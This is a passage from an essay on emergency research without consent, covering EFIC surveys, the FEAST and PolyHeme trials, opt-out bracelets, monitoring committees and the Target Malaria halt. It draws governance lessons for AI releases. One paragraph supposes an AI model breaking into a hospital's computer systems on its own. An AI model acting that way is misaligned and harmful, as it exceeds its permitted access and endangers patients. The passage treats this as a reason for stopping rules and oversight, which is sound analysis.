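| What researchers asked about | Approved | Not opposed | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFIC in principle | 58.4% | 75.2% | 24.8% |
| Enrolling a family member | 68.6% | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| Enrolling the respondent | 73.0% | 84.3% | 15.7% |
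| Running the trial in the community | 86.5% | 92.3% | 7.7% |

A researcher could therefore accurately report support anywhere from 58% to 92%, depending on which question they cited. The questions came from different trials, so some of the gap may reflect who answered. But Stephens and colleagues found a similar gap within one survey, where 55.8% of respondents would want a relative in the trial and 88.0% thought it should take place in their community. They suggest that respondents may have grown more comfortable as they went through the survey, because the community question came late. People may also find it easier to accept a risk to the community than to themselves.

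Small differences in how questions are worded may matter too. Some researchers asked whether people would "want" to be in a trial, and others asked whether they would "be okay with" it. Feldman and colleagues found that hospitals in the same trial sometimes worded their questions differently, and called for standard questions.

Counting neutral answers as support is fairly common. The 92% in the sedative trial includes people who were indifferent to enrolment without consent. *Protocol for a parallel-group, superiority randomized controlled trial*, which concerns a phone app that alerts bystanders to a cardiac arrest, reports that 95% of 187 online respondents felt between "very comfortable" and "neutral" about the research. Both figures are true, but a reader could easily mistake them for approval rates.

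The way researchers find people also changes the result. In Feldman and colleagues' data, 89.9% of people researchers approached at places such as meetings and fairs approved of a trial in their community, compared with 80.6% of those they telephoned at random. But 53.8% of the first group approved of EFIC in principle, compared with 68.2% of the second, so no simple correction would make the two methods agree.

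Researchers may also misread objections. When Stephens and colleagues asked people why they were concerned about joining the trial, 38.2% answered that patients should not lose the right to consent. The researchers thought these people had misunderstood the question, or that it was badly worded, because it had already said that the patient could not consent. But some may have understood the question and objected to enrolling patients without consent.

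### Deliberation and language models

In the deliberative sessions, 102 people from communities with high rates of childhood injury chose between three ways of enrolling a child in a trial for badly injured children. Fifty-six wanted researchers to try to reach a parent first and use EFIC only if that failed. Thirty-two would allow EFIC without any attempt to reach a parent, and 13 would accept only written consent. One person rejected all three.

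A yes-or-no survey of the same people might have shown that 86% accepted EFIC without revealing the condition most of them attached to it. Researchers can act on that condition, since EFIC already requires them to look for a representative whenever the treatment window allows. About 77% of participants said they had learned enough to make an informed decision about the trial, but the study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that they understood more than people who answer surveys.

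Discussion can also make people more favourable to a trial without making them more aware of its dangers. Dickert and colleagues studied consultation for a brain injury trial, and *Key stakeholder perceptions about consent to participate in acute illness research* gives their sample as 2,612 people. *Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey* (Campwala, Guyette and colleagues, 2020) reports that more extensive consultation was associated with greater acceptance of EFIC and better recall of the study, but poorer recall of its risks. Researchers who run long sessions should therefore test whether people remember the risks, as Target Malaria tested understanding in Bana.

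Interviews and discussions produce a lot of text, and IRB members have limited time to read it. PECARN, a US research network for children's emergency care, describes using language models for some of this reading in *Can AI Help Us Better Understand Community Perspectives in Clinical Trials?* Researchers gave several models, including GPT-4, more than 3,600 answers from 102 interviews about the seizure trial. The models agreed with human reviewers more than 95% of the time on whether an answer expressed support or concern, and they sorted answers into themes nearly as well as people did. However, they tended to rate feelings as more extreme than the reviewers did.

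Newer models would probably do better, but 5% of 3,600 answers is still 180, and the rare objection that nobody had thought of may be among them. An IRB could use a model to find objections quickly, then read those answers in full along with a random sample of the rest. An AI developer should not use its own model to summarise what people think of that model unless someone checks the summaries.

### What patients and families said afterwards

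Campwala and colleagues interviewed people who had experienced a real emergency, rather than asking people in a waiting room to imagine one. They telephoned people from a trial that gave plasma, the liquid part of blood, to bleeding patients in air ambulances. They completed 93 interviews, 36 with patients and 57 with relatives or others who had signed for them. About 90% were glad of the enrolment, and 88% accepted the use of the exception from informed consent (EFIC) in their own case. None had heard of the trial beforehand, and 48% did not remember the enrolment.

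Their approval also depended on how the trial turned out. After hearing that plasma had reduced deaths, 95% accepted EFIC in their own case, but only 80% did when asked to imagine that plasma had made no difference or done harm. Even after hearing the good result, only 43% agreed with assigning treatments at random. Many of them seem to have approved of the treatment rather than the experiment.

Patients and relatives gave similar answers. Relatives of patients who had died and relatives of survivors also gave similar answers, but only nine bereaved relatives took part. Campwala and colleagues cite an earlier study in which patients who recovered well were more likely to approve of their enrolment. They could conclude little about race from their own sample, since 82 of the 93 respondents were White and one was Black.

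Studies of other trials without prior consent found similar approval. *Attitudes of patients and family members towards deferred and waived consent* found that 81.3% of 32 survivors and relatives from a cardiac arrest trial supported enrolment without prior consent. *Parental Perspectives on a Trial Using Waived Informed Consent at Birth* (Katheria, Schmolzer and colleagues, 2023) reported that 92% of 121 surveyed parents of newborns considered the waiver acceptable.

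These figures probably leave out many of the unhappiest people. Campwala and colleagues reached only 26% of the living patients for whom they had correct contact details. Johnson and colleagues interviewed 18 parents of children in the seizure trial, and none said they would have refused. But the interviews included only parents who had agreed to continue, and 140 others had withdrawn their children in the trial's first 14 months.

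The 18 interviews revealed a problem that the earlier consultation had not: some parents did not understand that their child had been in a study, and one confused research with laboratory tests. On most other subjects, parents raised the same themes as the people consulted beforehand, which suggests that consultation can predict many of families' concerns. However, most of the 18 parents were also White, so the themes may have matched partly because similar people were chosen.

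### Whether consultation changes trials

Of the 41 trials with an exception that had sent material to FDA by October 2017, 27 included survey results. The number of surveys per trial ranged from 6 to 7,453. FDA requires researchers to file evidence of public disclosure but not of consultation, so the share that included surveys, about two-thirds, is not a compliance rate. One trial published 2,079 survey responses that never reached FDA's files. The 14 trials that sent no survey results may have consulted people by other means, or run surveys without sending FDA the results.

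Even less is recorded about what researchers did with the answers. In the sedative trial they changed documents and staff training, and in Pittsburgh they changed the consultation plan. None of the studies described here reports a trial that an IRB refused because of public opposition. Feldman and colleagues could not have found one, because they looked only at trials that had already received an exception. Researchers may also drop plans they expect the public to dislike, an effect that *Clinical research without consent in adults in the emergency setting* mentions as an assumed benefit of consultation.

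Feldman and colleagues want FDA to require a record of how researchers change each trial in response to the community. FDA could also publish how often IRBs cite public opposition when they reject a trial, since sponsors already have to send FDA the reasons.

### Respect, information or formality

Researchers disagree about what consultation is for, partly because FDA never clearly said. Some see it as a form of respect. In a proposal that Tisherman cites, the ethicists Dickert and Sugarman argue that consultation can reduce risks, increase benefits and make research more legitimate, because the community shares responsibility for it. Others see it as a way to gather information. *Use of deferred consent for severely ill children* holds that consultation can alert researchers to cultural concerns they had missed, but cannot substitute for consent or make an unethical study ethical. A 2006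 workshop did not settle the question.

A sceptic could call consultation a formality, because IRBs have no threshold for approval, researchers rarely record what they changed, and the public seldom notices. In three studies that Tisherman cites, 5% to 10% of potentially eligible people knew about the trial in question. Consultation also takes money and time that could go into finding better treatments. Lewis and colleagues report that earlier trials spent $50,000 to $60,000 per hospital and took up to three years, although their own trial spent about $19,000 per hospital, including public disclosure.

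Defenders can reply that low awareness is a failure of publicity, and that a few well-chosen people can improve a trial even if the rest of the city never hears of it. Patients in the plasma trial seem to agree, since 82% thought it important to inform and consult the community beforehand, although none remembered this happening. Defenders can also argue that how much consultation a trial needs is meant to depend on its risk, so a light procedure for two familiar sedatives isn't necessarily a sham.

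The evidence best supports consultation as a way to gather information. Consultation can also show respect, but only if researchers are willing to change something that matters to the people they ask. *The ethical value of consulting community members in non-emergency trials* recommends consulting while researchers can still modify a study or abandon the waiver of consent. If consultation starts after the design is final and can change only the leaflets, it comes close to the formality that sceptics describe.

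### What an AI developer could copy

An AI developer could start with paid studios for the people its model is most likely to harm, such as hospital IT staff and patients with urgent needs. Participants could help decide which safeguards to test and who should get access first. A survey could then show how common their worries are. Consultation and disclosure in the sedative trial cost about $113,000 in total, excluding the coordinating centre's work, so a large AI company could easily afford a much more thorough process.

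As with the test of understanding, an outside body should run the survey. It should report each affected group's answers separately and count neutral answers separately from approval. The developer should keep a public log of what people asked for, what it changed and why it refused the rest. It should also consult people again after a release, including those the model harmed, because the plasma trial showed that approval depends partly on results nobody knows in advance.

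Even a well-run survey would not give the developer permission, because the overall approval rate may barely reflect the views of the people most at risk. Suppose researchers survey 1,000 people, of whom 50 depend on hospitals that the model could help criminals attack. If 80% of the other 950 approve, overall approval is 77% when only 10 of the 50 approve and 81% when all 50 do.

Survey respondents also have no authority to agree for anyone else, and they usually cannot set conditions or withdraw their approval if the developer changes its plans. Even in an EFIC trial, 90% approval in a survey would not oblige the IRB to allow the trial.

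## Disclosure, refusal and the power to stop

If the IRB approves a trial despite objections raised during consultation, the people who objected have to rely on the remaining protections. Researchers must announce the trial, people can refuse to join and can leave later, and an independent committee can recommend ending it.

### From the announcement to the recovery room

Under the EFIC rule, researchers must tell the community about a trauma trial's plans, risks and expected benefits before it starts. People who hear about a trial at their local hospital and want no part in it can usually ask for a bracelet, so that ambulance crews know to leave them out, or for a place on an opt-out list. The rule does not mention bracelets or lists, but researchers commonly offer them.

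Suppose instead that she never hears of the trial and arrives unconscious. If researchers cannot reach a representative or relative within the treatment window, they may enrol her. They must tell her about the trial once she improves, even if her family already knows. If she dies before they reach anyone, the FDA still expects them to inform her family where feasible.

A patient who decides to leave an emergency trial has probably already had the treatment, and researchers will keep checking what happens to her. In Relias Media's *Ethical use of emergency exceptions to consent*, the emergency physician Michael Sayre explains that the FDA requires this follow-up because withdrawals can distort the results. If patients harmed by a drug were the most likely to leave, the drug would look safer than it is. Sayre thought it was not very intrusive to check whether a former participant was alive,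 but that most people would object to researchers taking blood samples.

### Deferred consent in Britain and in FEAST

British researchers can enrol emergency patients first and ask for consent later. They did this in a recent trial that compared whole blood with standard transfusion for injured patients and randomised 942 people, according to Critical Care Reviews. The researchers asked survivors for written consent once they were able to give it, and asked a legal representative if a patient was unable to. *‘The Words Will Pass with the Blowing Wind’* (Molyneux, Njue and colleagues, 2013) describes consent at that stage as only permission to remain in the study.

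Molyneux and colleagues studied consent in FEAST, a trial in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda in which parents could refuse beforehand. The trial tested whether children with fever and shock, a dangerous failure of blood circulation, did better with a rapid infusion of fluid. International guidelines recommended giving fluid within 15 minutes of diagnosing shock, but a full consent discussion took 20 to 30 minutes. When a child needed immediate resuscitation, or a parent was too distressed to follow the discussion, staff explained the research at the bedside in two to five minutes and asked whether the child could take part. They asked for full written consent once the child was stable.

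Of the 3,170 children in the trial, 1,534 joined after their parents gave full consent. Another 1,501 joined after the short version, and their parents gave full consent later. The other 135 died before staff could ask for full consent. According to *Use of deferred consent for severely ill children*, the researchers decided not to approach these parents, partly because the parents might blame themselves for having agreed. The researchers kept the children's data, with the ethics committees' permission, because early death was the trial's main outcome.

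Parents of 293 eligible children refused at the start. Only 0.4% of those who had agreed, about 13 families, withdrew later. Most parents who objected had presumably refused already, so few withdrawals would be expected. Asking before treatment, whether briefly or in full, let hundreds of families keep their children out of the trial, which the British procedure could not have done. The trial's figures do not show how many of these families had heard only the short version.

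Refusal rates varied widely between hospitals. In Kilifi, Kenya, where researchers had run trials for over 20 years, 36% of parents refused, compared with 4% in Soroti, Uganda, where FEAST was the first major research project. Families in Soroti normally had to buy many of their own medical supplies, but every child in the trial got a pack of these. Some parents there may have felt they could not afford to refuse.

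The short explanation was also too hopeful. Staff told parents they were trying "new treatments that we think will work better". In January 2011, FEAST's monitoring committee stopped the trial because rapid infusions had shown no benefit and might be doing harm. A brief request for permission should at least say that the new treatment could be worse.

FEAST did less than an American trial to inform the wider public. Its researchers told hospital staff and parents on the wards about the trial, but not chiefs or community leaders, because they feared starting rumours. Asking a family at the bedside probably protects them better than a public announcement they never see. But it works only if someone is there to answer for the patient, and an unconscious driver may be alone.

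### The PolyHeme trial

American ambulances at the time did not carry blood, so crews gave bleeding patients salt water, which replaces lost fluid but carries no oxygen. Northfield Laboratories, an Illinois company, developed an alternative called PolyHeme, a solution of modified haemoglobin (the oxygen-carrying protein in red blood cells) that suited every blood type. *Controversial blood trial continues*, by Agres, reports that the FDA approved a trial without patients' consent in March 2003. Researchers began treating patients in 2004.

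Ambulance crews gave injured patients with a systolic blood pressure of 90 or lower either PolyHeme or saline, chosen at random. At the hospital, the saline group received blood as needed, while the PolyHeme group continued to receive PolyHeme, up to six units in the 12 hours after injury, before doctors turned to stored blood. Hospital staff tried to get consent for this second stage, but patients stayed in the trial unless someone formally withdrew them.

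Three ethicists, Ken Kipnis, Nancy King and Robert Nelson, objected to the hospital stage in an open letter to IRBs. The ambulance stage met the EFIC condition that available treatments be unproven or unsatisfactory, but the hospital had blood, the standard treatment for severe bleeding. The ethicists supported the ambulance stage and agreed that comparing PolyHeme with blood was worthwhile, but only in patients who had consented. They also suspected that the 12-hour period imitated a battlefield, where evacuation can take that long. The median journey to hospital in the trial took 26 minutes, so injured civilians may have run a risk mainly for soldiers' benefit.

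Several IRBs had already noticed the problem, and some had withheld approval because of it. The EFIC rule requires notice to FDA and the other IRBs, but the ethicists could not confirm that anyone had given it. They tried to warn the other IRBs but could not get a list of contacts in time. Senator Charles Grassley (2006) sent their letter to FDA in March and noted that four of the 31 hospitals had by then suspended recruitment.

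The public had also not heard about an earlier trial. Between 1998 and 2000, Northfield tested PolyHeme in surgery for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery. Ten of the 81 patients on PolyHeme had heart attacks, compared with none of the 71 who received real blood, according to Medical Device Daily. Two of the ten died. If PolyHeme had no effect on heart attacks and patients were assigned at random, the chance that all ten would occur in the PolyHeme group would be about 1 in 700.

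BioCentury's *Northfield releases PolyHeme ANH data* (2006) records that the Wall Street Journal reported the heart attacks in February 2006 and that Northfield released the data the next month. By then, researchers had enrolled more than 600 of a planned 720 trauma patients. People at the public meetings did not have these figures when they were deciding whether to ask for a bracelet. The FDA did, and it called them "alarming" but not alarming enough to stop the trauma trial, according to Fierce Biotech's *Northfield controversy grows over trial data*.

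#### Northfield's defence

Northfield denied hiding anything. It said it had sent the FDA the full data and had not discouraged publication, and that the aneurysm trial had led to three publications (BioCentury, *Northfield off on WSJ report*, 2006). Its chairman, Steven Gould, said in the Associated Press' *Study using fake blood attacked* that PolyHeme had not caused the heart attacks and that the company had stopped the trial because enrolment was falling.

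Later evidence partly supports Gould. In the trauma trial, doctors reported heart attacks in 3% of PolyHeme patients and 1% of the others. But an expert committee that reviewed every patient's records, without knowing who had received PolyHeme, found no discernible difference. Trauma patients, whose average age was 37, may also have been less prone to heart attacks than patients having aneurysm surgery. None of this justifies leaving the public uninformed in 2004, when the best available evidence suggested a serious risk.

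Defending the hospital stage, a company spokeswoman told Agres that early transfusions can harm trauma patients' immune systems and that the trial met the conditions for waiving consent. The ethicists had accepted that blood has risks, but replied, in effect, that every treatment does, and that if an imperfect treatment counts as "unsatisfactory", the rule would let researchers skip consent in almost any emergency. The ethicists' argument is stronger, because the rule exists for patients who have no good option.

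#### The deaths and the decision

Researchers enrolled 714 patients at 29 trauma centres. Within 30 days, 13.4% of those assigned to PolyHeme had died (about 47 of 350), compared with 9.6% of the others (about 35 of 364). Lepley, writing for Virginia Commonwealth University, gives 46 of 349 and 36 of 365, probably because one patient assigned to PolyHeme received salt water instead.

The difference was not statistically significant, but that does not mean PolyHeme was as safe as standard care. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about one fewer death per 100 patients on PolyHeme to eight or nine more. Northfield said most of the extra deaths were among people who should not have been in the trial, according to FDAnews' *Deaths reported among patients given Northfield's blood substitute*. Among patients treated according to the plan, the death rates were closer, at 11.1% on PolyHeme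 and 9.3% on standard care. However, ambulance crews would make similar mistakes in ordinary use, and removing patients afterwards can make randomly assigned groups differ in other ways.

The trial's published report concluded that PolyHeme's benefits outweighed its risks when blood is needed but unavailable. The trial was badly suited to showing this, because blood was usually less than half an hour away. Patients on PolyHeme went an average of 14.1 hours before a transfusion, compared with 1.5 hours for the other patients, but *Hemoglobin-based oxygen carrier* points out that the trial's rules withheld blood from the PolyHeme group for the first 12 hours. The trial missed its target of ruling out an unacceptable increase in deaths over standard care. The FDA refused to approve PolyHeme in May 2009, and Northfield filed for bankruptcy (*Hemoglobin-Based Oxygen Carriers* (2023)).

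As intended under the EFIC rule, hospitals told their communities about the results, but not always clearly. Lepley's announcement opened with the statement that PolyHeme "may improve survival" when blood is unavailable, and gave the death counts further down. Duke Health reported the death rates and said that outcomes were similar with either treatment because the difference was not significant. The hospitals that ran the trial were poorly placed to explain its failure, and an independent summary would have served residents better.

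### How much an opt-out protects

Residents could opt out of the PolyHeme trial by wearing a light-blue wristband with the words "I decline the Northfield PolyHeme Study", but they first had to learn that the trial existed. At Duke, they could request a wristband by mail, phone or email, according to Duke Health's *PolyHeme Trial to Begin Monday at Duke University Hospital*. In an earlier letter to FDA, Grassley (2006) doubted that any hospital had managed to warn its community properly. A Chicago hospital had made an extensive effort, but its meetings drew an average of no more than five people. Anyone passing through one of the 18 states in the trial could also be enrolled.

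The table compares what researchers recorded in five trials.

| Trial | Awareness | Opt-out requests | Would refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyHeme | 8% of 497 people in an Albany emergency department | About 50 people in Richmond, Virginia | About a third strongly opposed taking part in such research |
| Seizure treatment for children | 12 of 304 enrolled participants | 158, after at least 4,335 patients received information | Not reported |
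| Plasma in air ambulances | None of 93 patients and relatives | Not reported | 8.6% |
| Clotting proteins, first 52 hospitals | Advertisements reached 11.8 million people | 4 | 15.2% of people surveyed |
| Cardiac arrest, one site | Not reported | 50 people | Not reported |

The Albany figures come from *Exception from Informed Consent Enrollment in Emergency Medical Research* (Triner, Jacoby and colleagues, 2007), which found that only 4% of respondents could name a risk or benefit of the trial. About half answered after the national press had covered the controversy, and awareness was still about 8%, according to *ED patients unsure about waiving consent* (2007).

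Suppose 1,000 people like these are at risk of injury, and a third of them would refuse. If 8% of those 333 have heard of the trial, at most 27 can opt out, leaving at least 306 who cannot. Even 27 is probably too high, because Triner and colleagues found that people who knew about the trial were more accepting of research without consent.

Telling people about a trial is also not enough to ensure that those who object opt out. In the survey for the clotting trial, about 2,600 people who had just read about it said they would not want to be enrolled, but Stephens and colleagues received only four requests to opt out. The opt-out page at the median hospital had 12 views.

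Most of these people probably had not changed their minds. The researchers planned to enrol 8,000 patients at 120 hospitals, or about 67 each, and the median American hospital served 1.7 million people. A typical resident therefore had about a 1 in 26,000 chance of being enrolled, which hardly justifies wearing a bracelet for years. A low number of requests is weak evidence that people agree to a trial, because someone can object to it and still sensibly do nothing.

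Those who do ask for bracelets often object on principle. *Why persons choose to opt out of an exception from informed consent* (2013) reports that, of 46 people who had requested a bracelet to opt out of the cardiac arrest trial, 87% objected to any research without consent, although 70% thought emergency research was important. An opt-out matters to these people even if the risk to them is tiny.

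An opt-out bracelet can still fail to prevent enrollment. On its opt-out page for MATIC-2, a trial in children that runs through 2028, the University of Alabama at Birmingham warns parents that their child might be enrolled anyway if the child isn't wearing the bracelet in the emergency department. Researchers would then destroy the data, but they could not undo the treatment.

Telling likely patients directly may work better than advertising. In the seizure trial described in *Variation of community consultation and public disclosure*, the number of people on the opt-out list was about 3.6% of the number informed, but the researchers had told few of the families whose children later had seizures. Requiring people to opt in would ensure that everyone enrolled knew about the trial, but Triner thought so few people would register in advance that researchers could enrol almost nobody.

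### Who can end a trial

Doctors in a trial see only their own patients, and often do not know which treatment each one received. A data monitoring committee sees the results from every hospital, grouped by treatment, while the trial is running. At points fixed in advance, it checks whether one group is doing much better than another. It can recommend stopping the trial if a treatment is harmful, as in FEAST, if the treatment clearly works, or if the trial is unlikely to give a useful answer.

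Researchers stopped FiiRST-2, a trial comparing concentrated clotting proteins with frozen plasma, for the last of these reasons. AABB's *FiiRST-2 Trial Bolsters Argument Against Coagulation Factor Use* (2025) reports that conditional power had fallen below 25%. Conditional power is the chance, given the results so far, that a trial would show the new treatment to be better if it ran to the end. Continuing would have exposed more patients to an experiment that would probably teach doctors little.

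Sponsors can also stop trials for their own reasons. CSL Behring ended the clotting trial in October 2024 after enrolling just under 1,400 of the 8,000 patients. The company's public notice, *TAP Trial Termination* (2024), gave slow recruitment as the reason, said there were no safety concerns and stated that people could take off their bracelets. Jansen (2025), one of the trial's researchers, called it a "business decision" and gave another reason that the notice omitted. Fewer patients had died than expected, which meant the trial needed more patients to show whether the treatment prevented deaths. The notice was otherwise a good example of disclosure because it stated plainly what had changed and where the results would appear.

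Regulators can prevent a trial from starting. FDA put a hold on a trial that the US Navy wanted to run with another company's blood substitute, and FDAnews reported that FDA's advisers voted against lifting the hold. This power matters because a monitoring committee mainly watches results. A committee could not have fixed the PolyHeme trial's consent procedure or told the public about the earlier heart attacks just by comparing deaths.

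### Refusing an AI model and escaping its effects

Anyone can decline to open an account with an AI company. This protects them from bad advice and keeps the company from collecting their conversations, but it doesn't affect what other people do with the model.

An opt-out bracelet can work in an emergency trial because the risk comes from a treatment that a doctor can withhold. A developer has no similar way to spare one non-user the effects of a general release. Better publicity might therefore fix a medical opt-out, but it would not fix an AI one, because even if every non-user knew about the release and objected, they would all still be exposed.

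Developers and governments could offer other protections instead.

Compensation would help people who had never heard of the model. Developers could pay into a fund before release, and the fund could pay victims once investigators found that an AI model had contributed to the harm, even if no one could prove which one. The fund would also give developers a reason to prevent harm if their payments rose with the damage their models did. But a company cannot pay more than it has, so if a disaster cost $10 trillion and the company responsible was worth $1 trillion, it would bear at most a tenth of the loss and have too little reason to prevent it. Money also cannot bring back the dead or satisfy people who object on principle, as most of those who asked for cardiac arrest bracelets did.

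Letting people exempt themselves from particular uses would come closer to a real refusal. A developer could keep a register of hospitals, water companies and similar organisations, and block its models from connecting to their systems without permission. One hospital's registration would cover all its patients, including those who had never heard of the register. The block could prevent many accidents, but criminals would try to disguise their targets, and anyone who downloaded a model could remove the block. People could also refuse to let a model make certain judgements about them, such as what a medical scan shows. That right would mean little if the hospital no longer employed anyone who could read the scan.

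A collective veto could prevent harm rather than compensating people for it afterwards. Representatives of the people most at risk could refuse a release, or refuse one particular ability, such as breaking into computers without supervision. They would need to see the developer's unpublished unfavourable results, or they would be deciding as the residents did who judged PolyHeme without knowing about the heart attacks. Veto holders could also misuse their power. Security companies might block a model because it would compete with them, and any group might demand payment for its agreement. Veto holders should therefore have to declare their interests and give reasons, and a public authority should be able to overrule them openly.

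No compensation scheme, register or veto fully replaces an opt-out. Compensation suits harms that are limited and repairable, and a register suits accidents in systems that people can list beforehand. A veto is most needed for harms too large to compensate or repair afterwards.

### What a monitoring body for AI would need

A monitoring body for AI would need to see everything a data monitoring committee sees and more. It should have the results of all the developer's safety tests, including those on earlier models, and reports of accidents and near misses inside the company. It would also need records of how customers misuse the model, with personal details removed where possible, and a way for hospitals and other outsiders to report harm to it directly. Its members should have no financial stake in the developer.

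The body would often have to investigate individual attacks and compare them with the developer's records, because overall statistics could miss a model's effect. Suppose criminals disable hospital computers 100 times in a typical month. Chance alone would often move that number by 10 and occasionally by 20, so a model that caused 10 extra attacks a month could easily go unnoticed. A staged release could provide a comparison, for instance if the developer opened access in some countries before others, although attacks across borders could make that comparison less reliable.

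The body should also agree with the developer on stopping rules before release, as monitoring committees do before a trial. One rule might suspend a model's ability to run code after a single confirmed case of it breaking into a hospital's computer systems on its own. Another might require a review if misuse passed a set level. Without such rules, the developer could argue after each incident that it was not quite serious enough to justify stopping.

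Access to information would not be enough without the authority to act on it, and this limits what outside assessors at AI companies can do. In medicine, a monitoring committee usually only makes recommendations, but IRBs and the FDA can stop a trial. Where no regulator has that power over AI, the monitoring body would need it by law or at least by binding contract. It should be able to halt new sign-ups, switch off a dangerous ability, withdraw a model from customers, stop its use inside the company and order the developer to warn those at risk. The developer should have to show that it has fixed the problem before restarting.

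None of these orders could affect downloaded copies, so the monitoring body would also need the power to stop a company from publishing a model for anyone to download.

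## When votes and governments contradict a community's agreement

The people with the power to stop a risky project may disagree with those who live beside it. In August 2025, Burkina Faso's government ended Target Malaria's work there, 11 days after a mosquito release that its own agencies had approved and the villages had agreed to. In the Florida Keys in 2016, the county voted for a release, but the suburb chosen to host it voted against it. AI developers who seek community agreement will need a rule for what to do when hospitals, voters and governments disagree.

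### From permit to halt in six weeks

The male mosquitoes that Target Malaria wanted to release in 2025 could breed, unlike the sterile males released at Bana in 2019. They carried a gene for an enzyme that cuts the X chromosome while sperm are forming, so most of their sperm carried a Y chromosome. In the laboratory, about 95% of their offspring were male, according to *No Mosquito in the Ointment* (2025), an investigation by the science news site T-Invariant. The mosquitoes had no gene drive, so their descendants would inherit the modification only at the ordinary rate.

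Target Malaria had the permissions it needed. It lists a biosafety authorisation dated 11 July, an environmental permit dated 15 July, approval from the health research ethics committee, and agreement from the communities at its field sites. On 11 August, researchers released about 16,000 male mosquitoes at Souroukoudingan, the village where the project's 2017 audit had found weaker understanding than in Bana. The same day, a coalition of Burkinabe critics known as CVAB called on the government to suspend the permit and publish the documents behind it.

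A week later, judicial police searched the research institute in Bobo-Dioulasso that ran the project locally. According to minutes of a later meeting between the researchers and the science minister, quoted in *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria* (Kupferschmidt, 2025), police sealed offices and laboratories as crime scenes and searched everyone in case the scientists had mosquitoes in their pockets.

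On 22 August, the Ministry of Higher Education, Research and Innovation announced that it had ended all the project's activities in the country. According to APA News, the ministry said the facilities had been sealed since 18 August and all remaining samples would be destroyed. Scientists killed the mosquitoes in their insectary, and a government team sprayed insecticide in Souroukoudingan to kill the released ones.

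The ministry that ended the project also supervises the National Biosafety Agency, which had authorised it six weeks earlier. T-Invariant reports that the minister had visited the institute in March 2024 and expressed support. Target Malaria's account of the halt does not mention any village withdrawing its agreement.

### What the government and the critics objected to

The government said little about its reasons. Adegoke (2025), in *Burkina Faso shuts down Gates-backed malaria research hub*, found no explanation in the government's statement. According to a library database's abstract of Kupferschmidt's article, the government cited a lack of public support and concerns about the research, but the abstract dates the release to 2023, two years too early. T-Invariant writes that officials wanted safer alternatives developed locally. APA News and AFP's *Burkina stops Gates Foundation's anti-malaria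 campaign* (2025) attribute a similar demand for safer alternatives to Ali Tapsoba, a spokesman for the critics. Officials may have adopted his demand, or T-Invariant may have wrongly attributed it to them.

CVAB objected mainly to the gene drive planned for later, which it argued could wipe out a whole species, with unknown and possibly irreversible effects on health and ecosystems. It also disliked that the mosquito eggs came from London and Italy. *Neocolonial Experiment*, a Gen-ethisches Netzwerk article from the African Centre for Biodiversity, adds that another malaria-carrying species might replace the one removed. It also says that the public never could comment on a comprehensive risk assessment before the 2019 release, and that Imperial College London exported eggs without the notification that an international agreement requires.

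After the halt, CVAB praised the government for protecting the country's scientific sovereignty. It also said that the regulators were overstretched and that the project had divided communities, but it gave no examples (EnviroNews Nigeria, *Burkina Faso lauded for terminating ‘Target Malaria’ project*).

The fear of gene drives is reasonable, but it is a reason to refuse a later release, so the government could have let the small study finish and refused the next stage. Critics might reply that each completed stage makes the next one harder to refuse. The complaints about documents and risk assessments, however, concerned the small study's own release, and the authorities could have answered at least some of them by publishing what they had relied on.

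Target Malaria did not contest the decision. It said on 28 August that it respected the sovereignty of governments, would comply with the ruling and wanted to keep talking to Burkina Faso (Target Malaria, 2025).

### False claims about the mosquitoes

The project had critics with real objections, but from late 2023 social media users also accused it of spreading dengue, although different mosquito species carry dengue and malaria. One activist with more than 600,000 followers told the New York Times that researchers had tricked illiterate leaders in Bana. When reporters visited, the village elders said they had read and signed the agreement and had seen no surge in dengue (Peltier, in *Russia’s Latest Target in Africa*). The activist often posted pro-Russian content but denied taking Russian money or joining a Russian campaign.

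T-Invariant's evidence does not establish its subtitle's claim that Russia "doomed" the project. Its main expert on this point, Joseph Siegle, works at a research centre funded by the US Department of Defense. He thought it reasonable to assume that Russian agents were involved, given Russia's influence in the country and its earlier campaigns against Western health programmes. T-Invariant also cites a French government agency's finding that the main channels of one Russian-backed outlet still had limited reach, and acknowledges that many African campaign groups act on their own initiative.

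It is also unclear how many people the false claims persuaded. When another coalition demanded an immediate halt in March 2024, WHO's *AIRA Infodemic Trends Report* (2024) counted only three posts on the subject that week, with 227 likes and 12 comments. The count excluded WhatsApp and private Facebook groups, so the audience was probably larger. AFP reported that some of the disinformation appeared on social media sites linked to the government. If so, the government may have been using the false claims rather than responding to people who believed them.

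### Whether better engagement could have prevented the halt

Several facts suggest that the halt was mainly political. The military government of Ibrahim Traoré, who seized power in a September 2022 coup, had cut ties with France and moved closer to Russia. In June and July 2025 it revoked the licences of 21 international or internationally funded organisations, according to AFP. In August, security forces detained seven staff of INSO, which advises aid groups on safety. Human Rights Watch's *Burkina Faso* describes these arrests as part of a wider pattern of action against non-governmental organisations. Target Malaria had received most of its $173 million from the Gates Foundation, which village discussions could not have changed.

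Hostility to Western money does not explain everything. The project operated for almost three years under Traoré's government, which approved the release in July. The release itself most likely made the project a more attractive target in August, because it gave critics an event to campaign against. T-Invariant says CVAB's demand on the day of the release was probably the final push. The timing fits, but nobody has shown that the demand caused the police search.

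The project also had few allies outside the villages. Its 2017 audit had found that understanding was weaker at the regional and national levels, and two civil society organisations left its discussion group after the 2019 release. T-Invariant reports that some Burkinabe scientists blamed poor communication, saying the project had failed to find common ground with civil society or explain itself clearly to the wider public. Barry and Barnhill (2025), in *Governing Emerging Technologies*, argue that the suspension involved sovereignty and legitimacy as well as science. Nourou Barry had done the interviews in Bana, so he had inside knowledge of the project's engagement work.

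More meetings in Souroukoudingan would probably have made no difference, since the village had already agreed. Work at the national level might have. The project could have asked the biosafety agency to publish its risk assessment before the release, and could have let a Burkinabe body that included sceptics run the trial. In August 2026, Think Global Health proposed a similar arrangement, in which developers would supply the mosquitoes and safety data, independent African-led groups would run the trials, and national authorities would approve them. Such a trial would have been harder to present as a foreign experiment, but a government that was closing foreign-funded organisations might still have stopped it.

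The halt was therefore probably a political decision, made easy by weak national support. Better evidence would include the ministry's records or a national opinion poll from before August 2025. Siegle told T-Invariant that it is not known exactly how decisions are made under this government.

A political decision can still be legitimate. Moloo argued in 2018 that the consent of a handful of residents was not enough for a technology that could spread so far, and a national government is an obvious body to decide for everyone else. But Burkina Faso's rulers took power by force, suspended the constitution and restricted the press, so their refusal and the approvals their agencies gave in July are both weak evidence of what the country's 24 million people wanted.

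### Africa since the halt

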